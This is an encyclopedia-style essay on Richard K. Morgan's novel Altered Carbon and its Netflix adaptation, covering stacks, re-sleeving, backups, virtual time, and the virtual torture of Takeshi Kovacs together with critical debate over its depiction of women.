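# Virtual interrogation and re-sleeving in Altered Carbon

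## How minds are stored and restarted in Altered Carbon

*Altered Carbon* is a science fiction novel by the British writer Richard K. Morgan. Gollancz published it, his first novel, in February 2002, and it won the Philip K. Dick Award in 2003. Morgan wrote two sequels with the same narrator, *Broken Angels* (2003) and *Woken Furies* (2005). Laeta Kalogridis later adapted the novel as a Netflix television series. The first season (ten episodes, February 2018) follows the novel's plot, and the second (eight episodes, February 2020) continues the story thirty years later. The whole setting follows from the invention of a device that records a personality so that it can start up again in another body. The SF Encyclopedia, in its entry *Morgan, Richard*, calls this a costly form of potential immortality.

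### The story of the novel

The narrator, Takeshi Kovacs, comes from the colony planet Harlan's World and once served in the Envoy Corps, an elite force of the UN Protectorate, which governs Earth and its colonies. After leaving the Corps he turned to crime. In the prologue an armed squad storms the flat where he and his partner Sarah are hiding and shoots them both. He wakes in a tank in Bay City, formerly San Francisco, some 180 light years from home, in the body of a stranger, a white man in his forties.

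Laurens Bancroft has paid to have Kovacs taken out of storage and put in a rented body. Bancroft is 357 years old and very rich, and six weeks earlier he died of a gunshot that destroyed his head. The police closed the case as suicide. Bancroft, restored from a backup, thinks that is absurd and wants Kovacs to find out who murdered him. His letter of hire, which appears in full in the German edition of Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2017), sets out the terms. Kovacs gets six weeks, and Bancroft covers his expenses and the rent on the body. If Kovacs succeeds, the remaining 117 years and four months of his prison sentence will be cancelled, and he will receive 100,000 UN dollars and a body of his choice at home. If he breaks the terms, or if he fails and Bancroft dies again, he goes straight back into storage.

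Kristin Ortega, the police lieutenant who closed the case, keeps a close watch on Kovacs. The critic Abigail Nussbaum (2018) explains in *A Political History of the Future* that she does so because he is wearing the body of her lover, Elias Ryker, a disgraced policeman serving two hundred years. Ortega has been struggling to keep up the mortgage on the body and wants it back undamaged, but Kovacs is careless with it.

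Reileen Kawahara, a crime boss for whom Kovacs once worked and whom he despises, recommended him to Bancroft. She is also behind Bancroft's death. Before Kovacs learns this, the staff of an illegal clinic torture him, and Kawahara threatens to have Sarah's stored mind tortured unless he drops the case. For the final assault on Kawahara, he runs himself in two bodies at once. Ortega is right that Bancroft fired the gun, and Bancroft is right that he was a victim of sorts. Kawahara and Bancroft's wife, Miriam, had him drugged, and he killed a prostitute and then shot himself, which destroyed his memory of the killing.

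### Stack and sleeve

Every human gets a stack in infancy, a small device at the base of the skull that records memory and personality. In *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs examines one from a dead assassin and finds it unimpressive. It is a blood-streaked, impact-resistant casing about as big as a cigarette butt, with fine filaments sticking out at one end. He can see why Catholics, who refuse to be restarted after death, might not want to believe that a soul fits inside. If the stack survives when the body dies, the mind can move into another body, known in slang as a "sleeve". Publishers Weekly, in its review *ALTERED CARBON*, notes that the mind arrives with its memory intact.

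Storage preserves a person's emotional state as well as their memories. In the first chapter of the American edition of *Altered Carbon* (Random House), Kovacs repeats a piece of prison wisdom that whatever you are feeling when you are stored, you will be feeling when you come out. He wakes in the tank thrashing, feeling his chest for bullet wounds with one hand and grabbing for a gun with the other. His new body has no wounds and the gun is 180 light years away, but he still feels the panic of the shooting, which for him has only just happened. Envoys learn to let go of fear before storage for this reason, though Kovacs notes that this works if you have time.

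Language, memories and training travel with the mind, but some traits stay with the body, or sleeve. Kovacs's new sleeve has a smoker's tight lungs and somebody else's scars, and when he signs his release he discovers that it has somebody else's handwriting too. It also has military reflexes. When a woman outside the prison holds out a leaflet, his arm flies up to block her before he can stop it, and he tells Ortega that it was only the sleeve. *Transhumanism, Ethics and Religion in Altered Carbon by Richard K. Morgan* (Foršek, 2019) quotes Kovacs as saying that wired-in reflexes and similar upgrades are physical, and that most of them never touch "the pure mind", which is the part that moves.

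Settling into a new body takes time. A doctor tells Kovacs to expect aches and to rest for a day or two. He finds his reflection harder to get used to. Even after nearly twenty years of changing bodies, he sees a stranger in the mirror for the first few moments before the face becomes his own. Later in the novel he loses that sense of ownership and strongly feels that somebody else is wearing his body while he is only a passenger, a condition known clinically as psychoentirety rejection. In the arrivals hall of the storage facility, families wait for relatives whose new faces they will not recognise.

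Minds also travel as data. In an interview about *Broken Angels* published by Penguin Random House, Morgan explains that the Protectorate's ships are slower than light, but its signals are faster than light. An army sent by ship to put down a rebellion would arrive decades late. Soldiers sent as data and put into local bodies would arrive on time, but they would be useless while they coped with strange limbs, strange gravity and a strange planet. The Protectorate created the Envoys to solve this problem by putting the training in the mind, where it survives the journey. The procedure also removes some ordinary human inhibitions, and Morgan doubts whether the result quite counts as a sane human being.

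### Backup

A stack is tough, but it is a single object, and a well-placed shot can destroy it. For most people that is real death, the kind nobody can reverse. Bancroft pays for a second recording somewhere else. Every forty-eight hours the device in his neck transmits its contents to a shielded stack at a company called PsychaSec, on Alcatraz, and he tells Kovacs that he doesn't even have to think about it. (Nussbaum says that the super-rich back themselves up daily, but Bancroft's own figure is the one in the novel.)

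The interval limits how much he can lose. If his body dies but the stack survives, he loses nothing. If the stack is destroyed too, he loses whatever has happened since the last transmission, from a few minutes to two days. To kill him permanently, an enemy would have to destroy both the stack and the recording on Alcatraz.

### Virtual and its clock

A technician can run a stored mind in a simulated world without a physical body, or connect a living person to such a world. In both cases, the mind has a simulated body with working senses. According to the fan site Fictionphile, it can feel every physical sensation, so the simulation works as well for pain as for pleasure. Kovacs compares it to the simulations that psychosurgeons use and says that from the inside there is no difference.

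Time runs faster in virtual than in the real world. Kovacs says that what might take days in the real world, virtual can do "in as many minutes". Taken literally, that is a day inside for every minute outside, or 1,440 to one. Ten minutes in the chair would last ten days, an hour would last two months, and an eight-hour shift would last about sixteen months. Kovacs is speaking loosely, so the ratio is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

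Much larger figures circulate. One reader's review of *Altered Carbon* describes captives living through several hundred years of torture in minutes. Three hundred years in ten minutes would need a ratio of nearly 16 million to one, about eleven thousand times the fastest rate Kovacs describes. Even at Kovacs's rate, a captive whose friends find him after only an hour has already spent two months in virtual interrogation.

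### Who gets another life

Everybody has a stack, but not everybody has a new body to put it in. Nussbaum describes how access to bodies depends on wealth. Insurance gives the middle class and those above them at least one or two further lives. Richer people buy genetically improved bodies grown to order, and the super-rich keep vaults of their own clones. The poorest can afford nothing. One father in the novel, called Victor Elliot in some versions and Vernon in the series, cannot pay to bring back his murdered daughter, though her mind is recorded. The authorities often use cheap synthetic bodies for parole hearings. Kovacs, who has worn several, compares it to living alone in a draughty house and says all the food tastes of sawdust.

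Money only partly explains why few people live for centuries, because most people who could go on choose to stop. An ordinary customer's new body ages, so they must go through old age again each time, which Kovacs calls "a wearying business" even with treatment. After two full lives, most people put themselves into storage. They come out now and then for a family occasion, and less often as the generations they knew thin out. Meths, the very rich who live for centuries, can avoid the decline by moving to a fresh clone, but Kovacs suspects that anyone who wants to continue, life after life, must also have been different from the start.

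In the Penguin Random House interview, Morgan says that death in this world is no longer the great leveller but one more unpleasantness that the rich can avoid. Nussbaum wishes he had developed this idea further. She argues that if bodies are property, the obvious trade is for poor people with beautiful or athletic bodies to sell them to the rich and live on the proceeds in worse ones. The novel briefly shows such a market, but Morgan is more interested in crime and punishment.

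### Reset, restore and copy

In Altered Carbon, "bringing someone back" can refer to three different things that happen to a mind. Suppose a pianist's last backup ran on Monday evening, and on Tuesday a captor puts her into a virtual environment and breaks her right hand there.

In a reset, the captor repairs only the captive's broken simulated hand and can then continue the interrogation. Her mind has been running the whole time, so she remembers the first break and knows what the second will be like. Because the hand is simulated, the captor can repeat this as often as he likes without a new body or a surgeon.

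If the captor instead kills her and destroys her stack, her insurers start Monday's recording in a new body. This is a restore. The woman who wakes has two good hands and no memory of Tuesday, including the pain, the captor's face, what he asked and what she told him. She may be the only witness to the crime, but she cannot describe it.

Somebody could also start Monday's recording while the captive is still in virtual. There would then be two pianists, one at home with uninjured hands and the other still captive with a broken hand. Both would remember Monday, but they would have separate experiences from then on, and nothing that happened to the woman at home would help the captive. This is copying, and when both copies have bodies it is called double sleeving, which is a crime in the setting.

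Restoring someone and copying them are mechanically the same. In both cases somebody starts Monday's recording, and the only difference is whether the woman from Tuesday is still running. This makes a restore look less like a rescue. If waking a second pianist at home does not get the captive out of virtual, it is hard to see why killing the captive first should change that. Bancroft would reject this argument. He tells Kovacs, "You can't kill me just by wiping out my cortical stack," and talks about his three and a half centuries as one unbroken life. He may be right, if what matters is that someone with his memories and character carries on. But the Bancroft who says this was started from a backup after the earlier one died, so his confidence does not settle the question.

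Ordinary re-sleeving, with the stack undamaged, is less puzzling because a single record stops and restarts, and nothing is lost in between.

### Where the series departs from the novel

The series keeps the stacks, sleeves, Meths and murder, but changes so much else that Fernandez Menicucci (2021), in *Mors Dei, Vita mea*, treats it as a loose adaptation of Morgan's trilogy and sets aside the comparison with the books. The changes to three relationships matter most for understanding what happens to captured and copied minds.

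In the novel, the Envoy Corps works for the government, people across the settled worlds fear it, and Kovacs is one of many who have left. In the series, the Envoys were rebels against the Protectorate, which wiped them out 250 years before the story begins, and Kovacs is the last of them. An interrogator in the novel who discovers that his prisoner is an Envoy might therefore have offended a very dangerous institution, while in the series there is no Corps left to retaliate.

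In the novel, Quellcrist Falconer is a revolutionary and poet who died long before Kovacs was born, and he admires her and likes to quote her. His instructor, Virginia Vidaura, taught him to let go before storage. Kalogridis combined the two women into one character for the series, where Falconer leads the Envoys, trains Kovacs and is the love of his life. In the series, she also invented the stack, working from alien designs. Morgan says in the interview that the assumption behind the novels is that humans developed the technology themselves.

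In the novel, Kawahara is a former employer of Kovacs, and Nussbaum sums up his view of her as a sadistic psychopath. She finds Kovacs useful and threatens somebody he loves to put pressure on him. On screen, she is instead his lost sister, who joined the Envoys with him and whom he believed dead. She wants him back and is obsessed with keeping him.

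## The interrogation of Kovacs in the novel

The people who torture Kovacs in the novel think he is Elias Ryker, the policeman whose body he is wearing, and they want answers that only Ryker could give. The interrogation takes place early in the book, well before Kovacs comes face to face with Kawahara.

### Mistaken for Ryker

In *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs's trail starts with Elizabeth Elliott, who was murdered and whose father cannot afford to bring her back. She worked at Jerry's Closed Quarters, a brothel in Licktown, a rough part of Bay City. Kovacs goes there as a customer and pays for time with a woman who calls herself Anemone. Once they are alone, he claims to be Elizabeth's mother, wearing a man's body for a secret job that will get her daughter back as payment. The story is plausible because people in the novel can change bodies. The woman tells him her real name, Louise, and promises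 to ask the others about Elizabeth's regulars if he comes back the next night.

Outside, a large man standing with some drug dealers stares at Kovacs. The dealers attack Kovacs, and the man runs. Kovacs chases him through the streets and the police join in, but the man escapes by shooting at their vehicle until it has to land. Ortega steps out and drives Kovacs back to his hotel.

Kovacs returns the following night in poor shape. He has just started to feel that somebody else is wearing his body, and he has left his new guns and knife behind because the Envoys taught him that weapons are a weakness. Louise is dead in the room where they talked, and her body shows marks of torture. An armed group walks in, calls him Ryker, and brings in the large man to identify him. He sticks to his story about being Elizabeth's mother, but they don't believe him. They take him to another building, strap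 him down and knock him out.

Jerry explains the mistake later, at gunpoint. Ryker had been put in storage for destroying suspects' stacks, so the criminals of Licktown knew him as a policeman who killed people permanently. When they saw his face and then Ortega with him, they assumed he was out of storage. They should have been more careful, because prisoners' bodies are regularly rented out or sold in Bay City, and a familiar face is weak evidence of who is inside. But people in the novel still recognise each other by their faces, out of habit, and Kovacs suffers for it, unable to tell his captors what Ryker knows even if he wanted to.

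### The body they give him

In the novel, Kovacs is interrogated in virtual reality, where he wakes in the body of a young woman. His physical body, which is Ryker's, stays unharmed in the clinic, and he wakes in that same sleeve when the interrogation is over. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Torture* also makes clear that the scene is virtual. Foršek mistakenly describes the episode as a re-sleeving into a female body and credits the television series with moving it into virtual reality.

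The simulation in *Altered Carbon* is thorough. While his interrogators use a blowtorch on him, Kovacs notices sunlight coming through a high window and, very faintly, "the sounds of a city full of people". Someone added the sunlight and the noise to the simulation, and there is no city outside the room.

Readers of the novel broadly agree that Kovacs's captors give him a woman's body to make the torture more effective. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that they presume a young woman to be more susceptible to extreme interrogation. A reader's review of *Altered Carbon* attributes the choice to a high sensitivity to pain, and the fan wiki TV Tropes adds that the simulated woman is menstruating, which supposedly makes the torture more efficient. The body probably helps his captors in other ways too. Kovacs's military reflexes belong to Ryker's nervous system, so he would have to do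 without them in virtual, and he is helpless in an unfamiliar body he did not choose.

Still, the practical reason is a bit weak. A simulation that can supply any body could presumably supply a man's body with heightened sensitivity. If so, the technology does not require a woman's body here, and both the captors and Morgan choose to use one.

Kovacs's situation reverses the lie he told Louise at the brothel the night before, when he claimed to be a woman in a man's body. He is now a man in a woman's body. Nobody could tell who he is from his appearance in either case, and his interrogators have now removed even the face that made them think he was Ryker.

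### Dying and starting again

Kovacs's interrogators torture him until he dies, repair the simulated body and carry on. He explains in *Altered Carbon* that digitised human freight (DHF), the setting's term for minds stored as data, has made it possible "to torture a human being to death, and then start again". Interrogators therefore gave up drugs and hypnosis long ago. Before stacks, interrogators who used force had to hold back somewhat, because a prisoner who died could not answer.

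"Start again" could mean a reset that leaves Kovacs's memory intact, or a restore from a recording made when he arrived. After ten resets he would remember all ten ordeals and expect another, whereas after ten restores he would remember at most one of the ten.

The novel clearly suggests that resets return Kovacs's virtual body to its starting state but leave his memories intact. He narrates the sessions one after another, and once he is out he looks back on days of torture. If his memories had also been reset each time, he would remember only the last stretch. TV Tropes reaches the same conclusion about the trilogy in general.

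Dying therefore gives Kovacs little relief. It ends his injuries and presumably the pain of that session, but he wakes in the same room, still remembering what happened, in an undamaged body that can feel everything from the beginning. A prisoner in an ordinary cell might pass out or hope to die, but Kovacs has already died and the interrogation continues.

According to TV Tropes, only someone with an iron will and a great deal of training can stand even small doses of this treatment, and enough of it will all but destroy anybody. During the sessions Kovacs thinks about Jimmy de Soto, a friend from the Corps who lost control of his mind in a battle at Innenin. Foršek connects de Soto's fate with Rawling 4851, a military virus that attacks digitised minds. It becomes fully active in about a hundred minutes, after which nobody can save the victim. De Soto tore out one of his own eyes. A doctor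 could have replaced the eye, or his whole body, without helping him, so it is easy to see why Kovacs would think of him while his captors keep giving him new bodies.

### How long it lasts

When Kovacs wakes in the clinic, he guesses that the days he has just been through took only hours outside. The novel never gives an exact ratio. His remark that virtual can do the work of days "in as many minutes" implies a much faster rate of 1,440 to one. TV Tropes gives a figure in between, eight to nine months inside for each day outside, or about 240 to 270 to one. The fans who wrote that entry were describing all three books and cite no page for the figure.

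| Basis for the ratio | One hour outside | Eight hours outside | One week outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovacs afterwards, if he means as many days as hours (24 to 1) | 1 day | 8 days | About 5½ months |
| TV Tropes, 8 to 9 months a day (240 to 270 to 1) | 10 to 11 days | 80 to 90 days | About 5 years |
| Kovacs's "as many minutes" (1,440 to 1) | 60 days | 16 months | Nearly 28 years |

The plot does not establish which rate in the table is correct, because the interrogation would fit into the night at any of them. Kovacs goes to the brothel in the evening and is back at his hotel before dawn, and in between his captors have to move him, connect him, question him, wake him and drive him away. Four days of torture would take four hours at the slowest rate, under half an hour at the middle one and four minutes at the fastest.

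The figures may not conflict, because the machines differ. Kovacs used virtual for fun when he was young, lying in a cramped booth he calls a coffin, with sticky electrodes on his skin. When he joined the gangs and had more money to spend, he says in *Altered Carbon*, "the ratio and resolution went up". Customers pay for speed, so a well-funded clinic could presumably run its captives' virtual time faster than a cheap arcade could.

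The middle figure is the most useful for an example because it lies between Kovacs's two remarks. Suppose that kidnappers take the pianist at six on a Friday evening and put her straight into virtual, and the police find her sixty hours later, at six on Monday morning. She has been in the room for 600 days at 240 to one, or 675 days at 270 to one, which is about twenty to twenty-two months. If her captors killed her once a day, she will remember at least 600 deaths. The police might still reasonably call the rescue quick, since she was missing for only a weekend.

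### How he gets out

Kovacs gets out by telling his captors that he is an Envoy. He is actually a former Envoy, but the claim is close enough to the truth to be dangerous to them. An Envoy has the backing of the whole Corps, while Ryker was a lone corrupt policeman who no longer had his department's support.

After one of the resets, Kovacs wakes unhurt and talks to Trepp, a woman from the group. She admits that she doesn't think he is Ryker and assures him that she wants no trouble. He offers to make no trouble for her if she helps with his investigation, and he wants to know where he is and why they brought him there. She says she will think about it, and the simulation fades.

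Trepp does not seem fully convinced by Kovacs's story. When he wakes in his own sleeve, she brings him his clothes and tells him that they are taking him to somebody who can confirm it. But even a modest chance that he is telling the truth is reason enough to pause, because more questioning could provoke the Corps to retaliate against all of them, while checking takes only an evening. If the prisoner really had been Ryker, or just a man with no powerful friends, it is hard to see what he could have said to stop the interrogation.

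### What he does to the clinic

Trepp and another man blindfold Kovacs and take him away in a flying limousine. On the way he hears Jimmy de Soto's voice, telling him to get out before the person they are going to see can ruin his investigation. When the man takes off the blindfold, Kovacs knocks him out, takes Trepp's gun, kills her with it and makes the driver land. Hours earlier, he had promised to make no trouble for her. TV Tropes notes that she comes back at the end of the book and saves his life.

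In *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs collects his guns from the hotel and returns to Jerry's the same night. He shoots the robot at the door and the people who seized him, then corners Jerry. Jerry admits that he had Elizabeth killed to protect his business after she tried to extort money from a Meth. Kovacs then threatens Jerry with real death unless Jerry takes him to the clinic. Unlike the deaths the interrogators could inflict on Kovacs repeatedly, this one would be permanent, and Jerry complies.

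At the clinic they pretend that Jerry is bringing his prisoner back. When a surgeon called Miller stops them, Kovacs takes Jerry's guns and kills everyone there, Jerry included. In another room he finds a machine operating on Louise's body while people watch. He kills the spectators and shoots the machine to pieces. Before the police arrive, he makes it look as though a shot took off Miller's head and leaves with it. The head probably still contains Miller's stack, so Kovacs may well be taking Miller's stored mind with him.

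The massacre may result from damage that the resets left behind, but the novel makes it difficult to be sure. Kovacs's body has no marks on it, yet within hours he hears a dead friend and kills a building full of people. However, he also hears dead friends at other times when he is under strain. Later in *Altered Carbon*, he tells a man called Curtis that the Corps burns out every instinct that limits violence and puts "a conscious will to harm" in its place. He might have done the same to anyone who crossed him. The episode does show that he remembers the interrogation and goes back for these particular people while the memory is fresh.

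### Older simulated tortures

Torture by simulation appeared in science fiction before *Altered Carbon*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites sophisticated virtual-reality tortures as early as Alfred Bester's *Tiger! Tiger!* (1956), better known as *The Stars My Destination*, where the hero, Gully Foyle, endures them. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos* (1990), a great many victims are kept in simulated agony as bait for a merciful God. Iain M. Banks's later *Surface Detail* (2010) has uploaded minds suffering endless punishment in virtual hells for their supposed sins. The same entry quotes George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) for the idea that torture has no purpose except itself. The torture in Morgan's clinic is more businesslike than in any of these works. The staff have no religious motive; they think Kovacs knows something and use the simulation to keep questioning him.

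### Morgan's defence, and the charge of sexism

Within months of publication, Morgan was answering readers who complained that parts of the novel had made them feel sick. He said in an interview with Bullock (2002), in *From The Vault*, that violence ought to be sickening and that a writer who includes it has to do it justice. He was particularly scornful of fiction in which interrogators slap people about a little before somebody rescues them. In the clinic scene, the interrogators go further than slapping and no rescuer comes. Morgan also said that he wanted readers to face their own ambivalence, because they all like to see the bad guys go down but like it less when a book makes them look at what that involves.

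That defence works better for the torture than for the revenge. In *Altered Carbon*, when Kovacs shoots his way into Jerry's brothel, his gun seems to sigh out its bullets "like branches blowing in a breeze". The line is pretty and unlikely to sicken anyone. SuperSummary's study guide takes such similes as a sign that violence has become routine in this world, and it may be right. But a reader who has just been through the torture with Kovacs is likely to enjoy the killing, and prose like that makes it easier. Morgan told Bullock that he found it therapeutic to write Kovacs, who came out of the side of himself he had to keep down as a language teacher, and some of that relief seems to have shaped how he wrote the revenge.

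A different complaint concerns the choice of a woman's body. Refinery29's *Why Are Dystopian Futures Always So Horrible To Women?* (2018) calls the book's version problematic because Kovacs suffers as a woman and then comes back as a man to take revenge. Foršek argues more broadly that if bodies in general are expendable in this society, women's bodies are doubly so. Kovacs can hardly look at Miriam Bancroft without remarking on her figure, and other people murder both Elizabeth and Louise for their own convenience. Foršek says that this can and should be construed as sexist, though it is no surprise in a dystopia. Nussbaum, writing for Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), has a milder objection to a related part of the plot, in which Meths kill young prostitutes for pleasure after promising them new bodies. She thinks this makes an extreme case of what could have been a more mundane horror.

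Kalogridis defends the novel, although she dropped the female body from her version. She told Refinery29 that the book contains a "scathing condemnation" of how women are treated, and that she understood what Morgan intended in this scene because the reader of the book never leaves Kovacs's mind. That seems a fair account of how the scene works. The reader stays with a tough male narrator while interrogators torture him in a woman's body, without his strength or reflexes. Morgan's remarks to Bullock are less helpful, because they explain why a writer should not tone torture down but not why Kovacs should be a woman for exactly as long as he is powerless.

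The charge is stronger when it comes to Louise. She gets one conversation, in which she agrees to help a mother find out who killed her daughter. Kovacs spends days as a woman in virtual interrogation and then walks out in Ryker's body, but Louise is tortured to death in her own body, out of sight. The next time Kovacs visits, he finds her corpse on the floor under the machine, and her death gives him a reason to be angry.

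## The interrogation of Kovacs in the Netflix series

The fourth episode of the first season, "Force of Evil", keeps the outline of the novel's clinic scene. Kovacs's captors mistake him for Ryker and torture him to death more than once in virtual reality. He then wakes in Ryker's body and kills everyone in the building. But he has a different interrogator, stays in a man's body throughout, and escapes in a different way. The episode also cuts between the clinic and a family dinner that is not in the novel.

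### An office that shuts for the holiday

Kovacs is interrogated at the Wei Clinic, which resembles an ordinary office apart from the work done there. Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 4* (2018), a scene-by-scene account, describes a large, clean, brightly lit facility with at least five interrogation rooms and a payroll department. Its business is "extracting data from unwilling subjects". The manager, Mr Phillips, looks in on two technicians, Al and Miles, and reminds them to finish on time for once. Miles makes a crude remark about a woman in payroll, and Al reminds him of their sensitivity training. The naked body of Alice, the show's version of Louise, lies behind them, and a machine cuts it up during the episode. TV Tropes adds that muzak plays while they work, and that the technicians call Kovacs selfish for holding out when they have a party to go to.

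Al and Miles torture Kovacs from consoles with a cheerful icon for each injury. In his review of *Altered Carbon*, Nick Joy found their complete indifference to him the most disturbing part of the horror. Den of Geek's *Altered Carbon Episode 4 Review* describes the icons as funny and suggests that such disdain for life is probably common among people with disposable bodies.

The office comedy only works if time in virtual passes at about the same speed as time outside. The technicians send in tools as the interrogator asks for them, and when he overruns, they have to stay late and miss a party. At the fastest rate in the novel, one more minute would have given him another day. In this episode, at least, the series drops the speed that makes virtual so frightening in the novel.

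### Dimi's questions

The interrogator first appears with the face of the man who kidnapped Kovacs, but he cannot maintain it, and Kovacs recognises him as Dimitri Kadmin, known as Dimi the Twin. Dimi is one of two copies of the same man, who thought of each other as brothers. The other copy died attacking Kovacs at his hotel. Dimi believes that somebody hired Ryker to kill him and wants to know who. He had also planted the evidence that Ryker destroyed the stack of an officer in CTAC, the Protectorate's military force.

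The clinic is doing a job, but Dimi wants revenge. His question has no answer because nobody hired anyone. When Kovacs finally says he is Ryker, Dimi hurts him anyway.

Dimi tells Kovacs that his virtual body has no combat reflexes, slow reactions, little strength or stamina, and weak bones. He then breaks Kovacs's arm. In the novel, the captors make Kovacs weaker by putting him in a woman's body, while in the series Dimi has technicians weaken a man's body.

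Dimi beats Kovacs with a chain, shoots him in the head, burns him alive and then starts on his legs with a blowtorch. Each death leads to a reset. At closing time Phillips has the technicians pull Dimi out, and Dimi complains that the clinic's programs are too weak. Phillips tells him "Everyone breaks" and offers something new from Beijing called Helminth, a word for a parasitic worm, which puts burrowing creatures into the captive's body. The clinic has used it only once, and that captive had a psychotic break. TV Tropes identifies her from a later episode as Lizzie Elliot. The staff see Helminth as a point of no return but don't seem reluctant to use it, and Metawitches describes Al and Miles as looking like children at Christmas.

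### What Falconer taught him

Between these sessions Kovacs remembers his training under Falconer. She warns her recruits that captors will torture them to death in virtual over and over until they either break or go insane. She also tells them about Iphigenia Deme, a rebel whom CTAC captured and killed a hundred times in virtual. Deme said she would confess, but only to the senior officers and only in the real world. When seventeen of them had gathered around her, she let herself get angry, which set off explosives that a surgeon had hidden in her body. Her interrogators had tortured only a simulated body, so her real body and the explosives in it were untouched.

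Kovacs knows how the story ends before Falconer tells him, because he was in CTAC at the time and had worked on the interrogation of her friend Deme. He survived only because he was too junior to attend the confession. Falconer now has to teach Kovacs, one of Deme's torturers, how to survive torture.

In the practice simulation, Kovacs wakes in chains in what seems to be his childhood home. He breaks the chains and beats the guards, but Falconer points out that his captors would send more. "You have to beat the player, not the game," she says. Her advice is that a captive should let interrogators believe they are winning, and wait. Later she teaches him to order the chains and guards out of existence, which he does. To leave the simulation, he must concentrate on whatever he cares about most, which turns out to be Falconer.

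### How he gets out

In the clinic, while Dimi reaches for another creature, Kovacs breaks the straps on the virtual table and falls to his knees in front of a hallucination of Falconer. He reaches into his own chest, takes out his heart and offers it to her. His physical heart stops at the same time, so the technicians have to bring him out of virtual and revive him.

Kovacs is now awake but still strapped to a real table, and Dimi is shouting at the technicians to put him back. Kovacs tells them that they have kidnapped a CTAC officer and that CTAC will hunt down everyone they care about. As evidence, he asks why the simulation included memories of Harlan's World when Ryker is an Earth policeman who has never been to another planet, and whether Ryker could stop his own heart. He promises to spare whoever lets him up. As soon as one hand is free, he grabs a gun from the next table, where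 the technicians have left his weapons, and kills all of his captors, about fifty people according to TV Tropes. He shoots most of them a second time, through the stack, and leaves with Dimi's head.

The lie is much like his bluff in the novel, except that he claims to belong to CTAC, which he left long ago, rather than to the Envoy Corps. The bigger difference is that in the novel he has to frighten his captors from inside a simulation they control, while in the series he forces his way out before telling the lie.

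Kovacs's trick of stopping his heart worked because Al and Miles had left his stack in a living body, so they faced an emergency when that body began to die. A more careful clinic would have taken the stack out and run it without a body, and there would have been no heart to restart and no reason to wake him.

### Whether discipline makes the pain unreal

Falconer teaches her recruits that virtual pain is real to the person feeling it. "To the mind, pain is pain," she says, a line quoted in the blog Father Son Holy Gore's review of *Altered Carbon*. In the novel, Kovacs says that "no kind of conditioning in the known universe" can prepare a person for this. Falconer gives nearly the same warning in the series, but conditions her recruits anyway. She tells them to accept that the pain will never stop and to scream or cry their way through it, without promising that it will hurt less. While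 Kovacs does so in virtual, his real body lies on the table, pale and shaking.

The episode is not entirely consistent about this. If Kovacs can delete a chain by telling it to go, it is hard to see why he can't delete a blowtorch, and by the end he is tearing out his own heart while declaring his love. A recap on the site Wherever I Look notes that the creature crawling into him causes no obvious discomfort. Viewers have also wondered why he didn't leave sooner if he knew how. Looper's *The Takeshi Kovacs Moment That Still Confuses Altered Carbon Fans* collects their answers: he had only ever practised, he was staying to find out what Dimi knew, or the writers needed time for the flashbacks. The first seems the best explanation within the story, because leaving takes enormous concentration and somebody is burning him. It also implies that discipline can't dispel the pain, since he would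 otherwise have had little trouble concentrating.

Den of Geek objects that controlling the simulation by willpower "makes absolutely no sense", even in this show. A partial answer is that the simulations take some of their contents from the people inside them. Falconer's practice program draws on memories of trauma, Kovacs sees the flat on Harlan's World where soldiers once shot him, and Dimi's face changes against his will. If people can alter a simulation without meaning to, a trained person might learn to do it on purpose. This explains control over a remembered flat better than control over the straps on somebody else's table.

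Captives without the training have no such power, and the episode is rather hard on them. Phillips says that everyone breaks, and the only other person to receive Helminth lost her mind through no fault of her own. But because the hero wins by following Falconer's rule that "your enemy is despair", viewers can easily conclude that the others gave in too soon. If kidnappers had taken the pianist to the Wei Clinic, she would have felt everything Kovacs felt, but she could not have stopped her heart or threatened her captors with the secret police.

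### Why Kalogridis kept him in a man's body

Kalogridis explained the decision to an io9 reporter visiting the set, in an interview that Gizmodo Australia republished. Before production began, she told Morgan that she would make two changes: this one and giving Lizzie Elliot a proper part. She said that Netflix had not objected to the original scene and that the decision was hers.

As she understood the novel, the captors use a woman's body because a woman feels more and endures longer, and she saw no way to get that across on television. Without the novel's access to Kovacs's thoughts, viewers would be looking at somebody else, and she told Refinery29 that the result would be "torture porn with an actress". She also told io9 that "the emotional maths doesn't add up" unless the person who suffers the torture is the one who does the killing in revenge.

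Showing Kovacs as a woman in the simulation would make sense under the setting's rules, since she and the man on the table would both be Kovacs. Violet Allen observes in Lightspeed's *Media Review* (2018) that everyone in the show accepts that the stack is the person and the body only an outfit. Kalogridis evidently doubted that viewers would accept this for the length of a torture scene, and she was probably right. Television viewers identify a character by his face, just as the criminals of Licktown identify Ryker by his.

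The series misses a chance to make viewers feel how strange the premise is, at the moment when it matters most to Kovacs whose body he is in. It could have asked that of them, since Season 2 briefly puts him in the body of a lounge singer, played by the South Korean singer and actress Jihae Kim, according to Syfy. But the singer is not there to be tortured, and the torture was what Kalogridis objected to. Bleeding Cool's *Altered Carbon Season 1, Episode 4 Recap* suggests that the change also avoided a convoluted return to Ryker's body, but in the novel Kovacs never physically leaves it.

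Viewers get one continuous performance from Joel Kinnaman, who said he spent a week of filming "crying for 14 hours a day". They also see a technician take away a very strong man's strength. Carrasco-Carrasco's *Takeshi Kovacs* reads Kovacs's hypermasculine body in the series as a warning about the commodification of bodies. The clinic scene supports that reading because other people can adjust and use even the toughest body in the show.

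At the premiere, Kalogridis made a larger claim, reported in Fandom's *‘Altered Carbon’ Women Promise ‘Equal Opportunity’ Violence, Nudity*, that the worst violence in the show happens to a white male body. That may be true of the violence the audience sees done to conscious people. But Alice is also in the room, naked and in pieces, while the real Kovacs is clothed. Metawitches complains that whenever the show hurts him, it has to hurt a woman too. Kalogridis took the woman's body out of the simulation but left another woman's body on a table nearby. Alice never gets revenge, and her death mostly serves to justify Kovacs's revenge.

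### The grandmother comes to dinner

While Dimi is interrogating Kovacs, Ortega stuns a violent prisoner, a huge tattooed skinhead, at the police station and borrows his body. She puts her dead grandmother's stack into it and takes her home for the Day of the Dead. Ortega's mother, a devout Neo-Catholic who believes people should not come back from the dead, is horrified. The children are delighted, especially when their great-grandmother announces from the bathroom that she is peeing standing up. Over dinner Ortega argues that a murder victim should be able to name the killer, and her uncle replies that the dead should not speak. Later the grandmother tells Ortega that death is part of life and asks her not to bring her back again.

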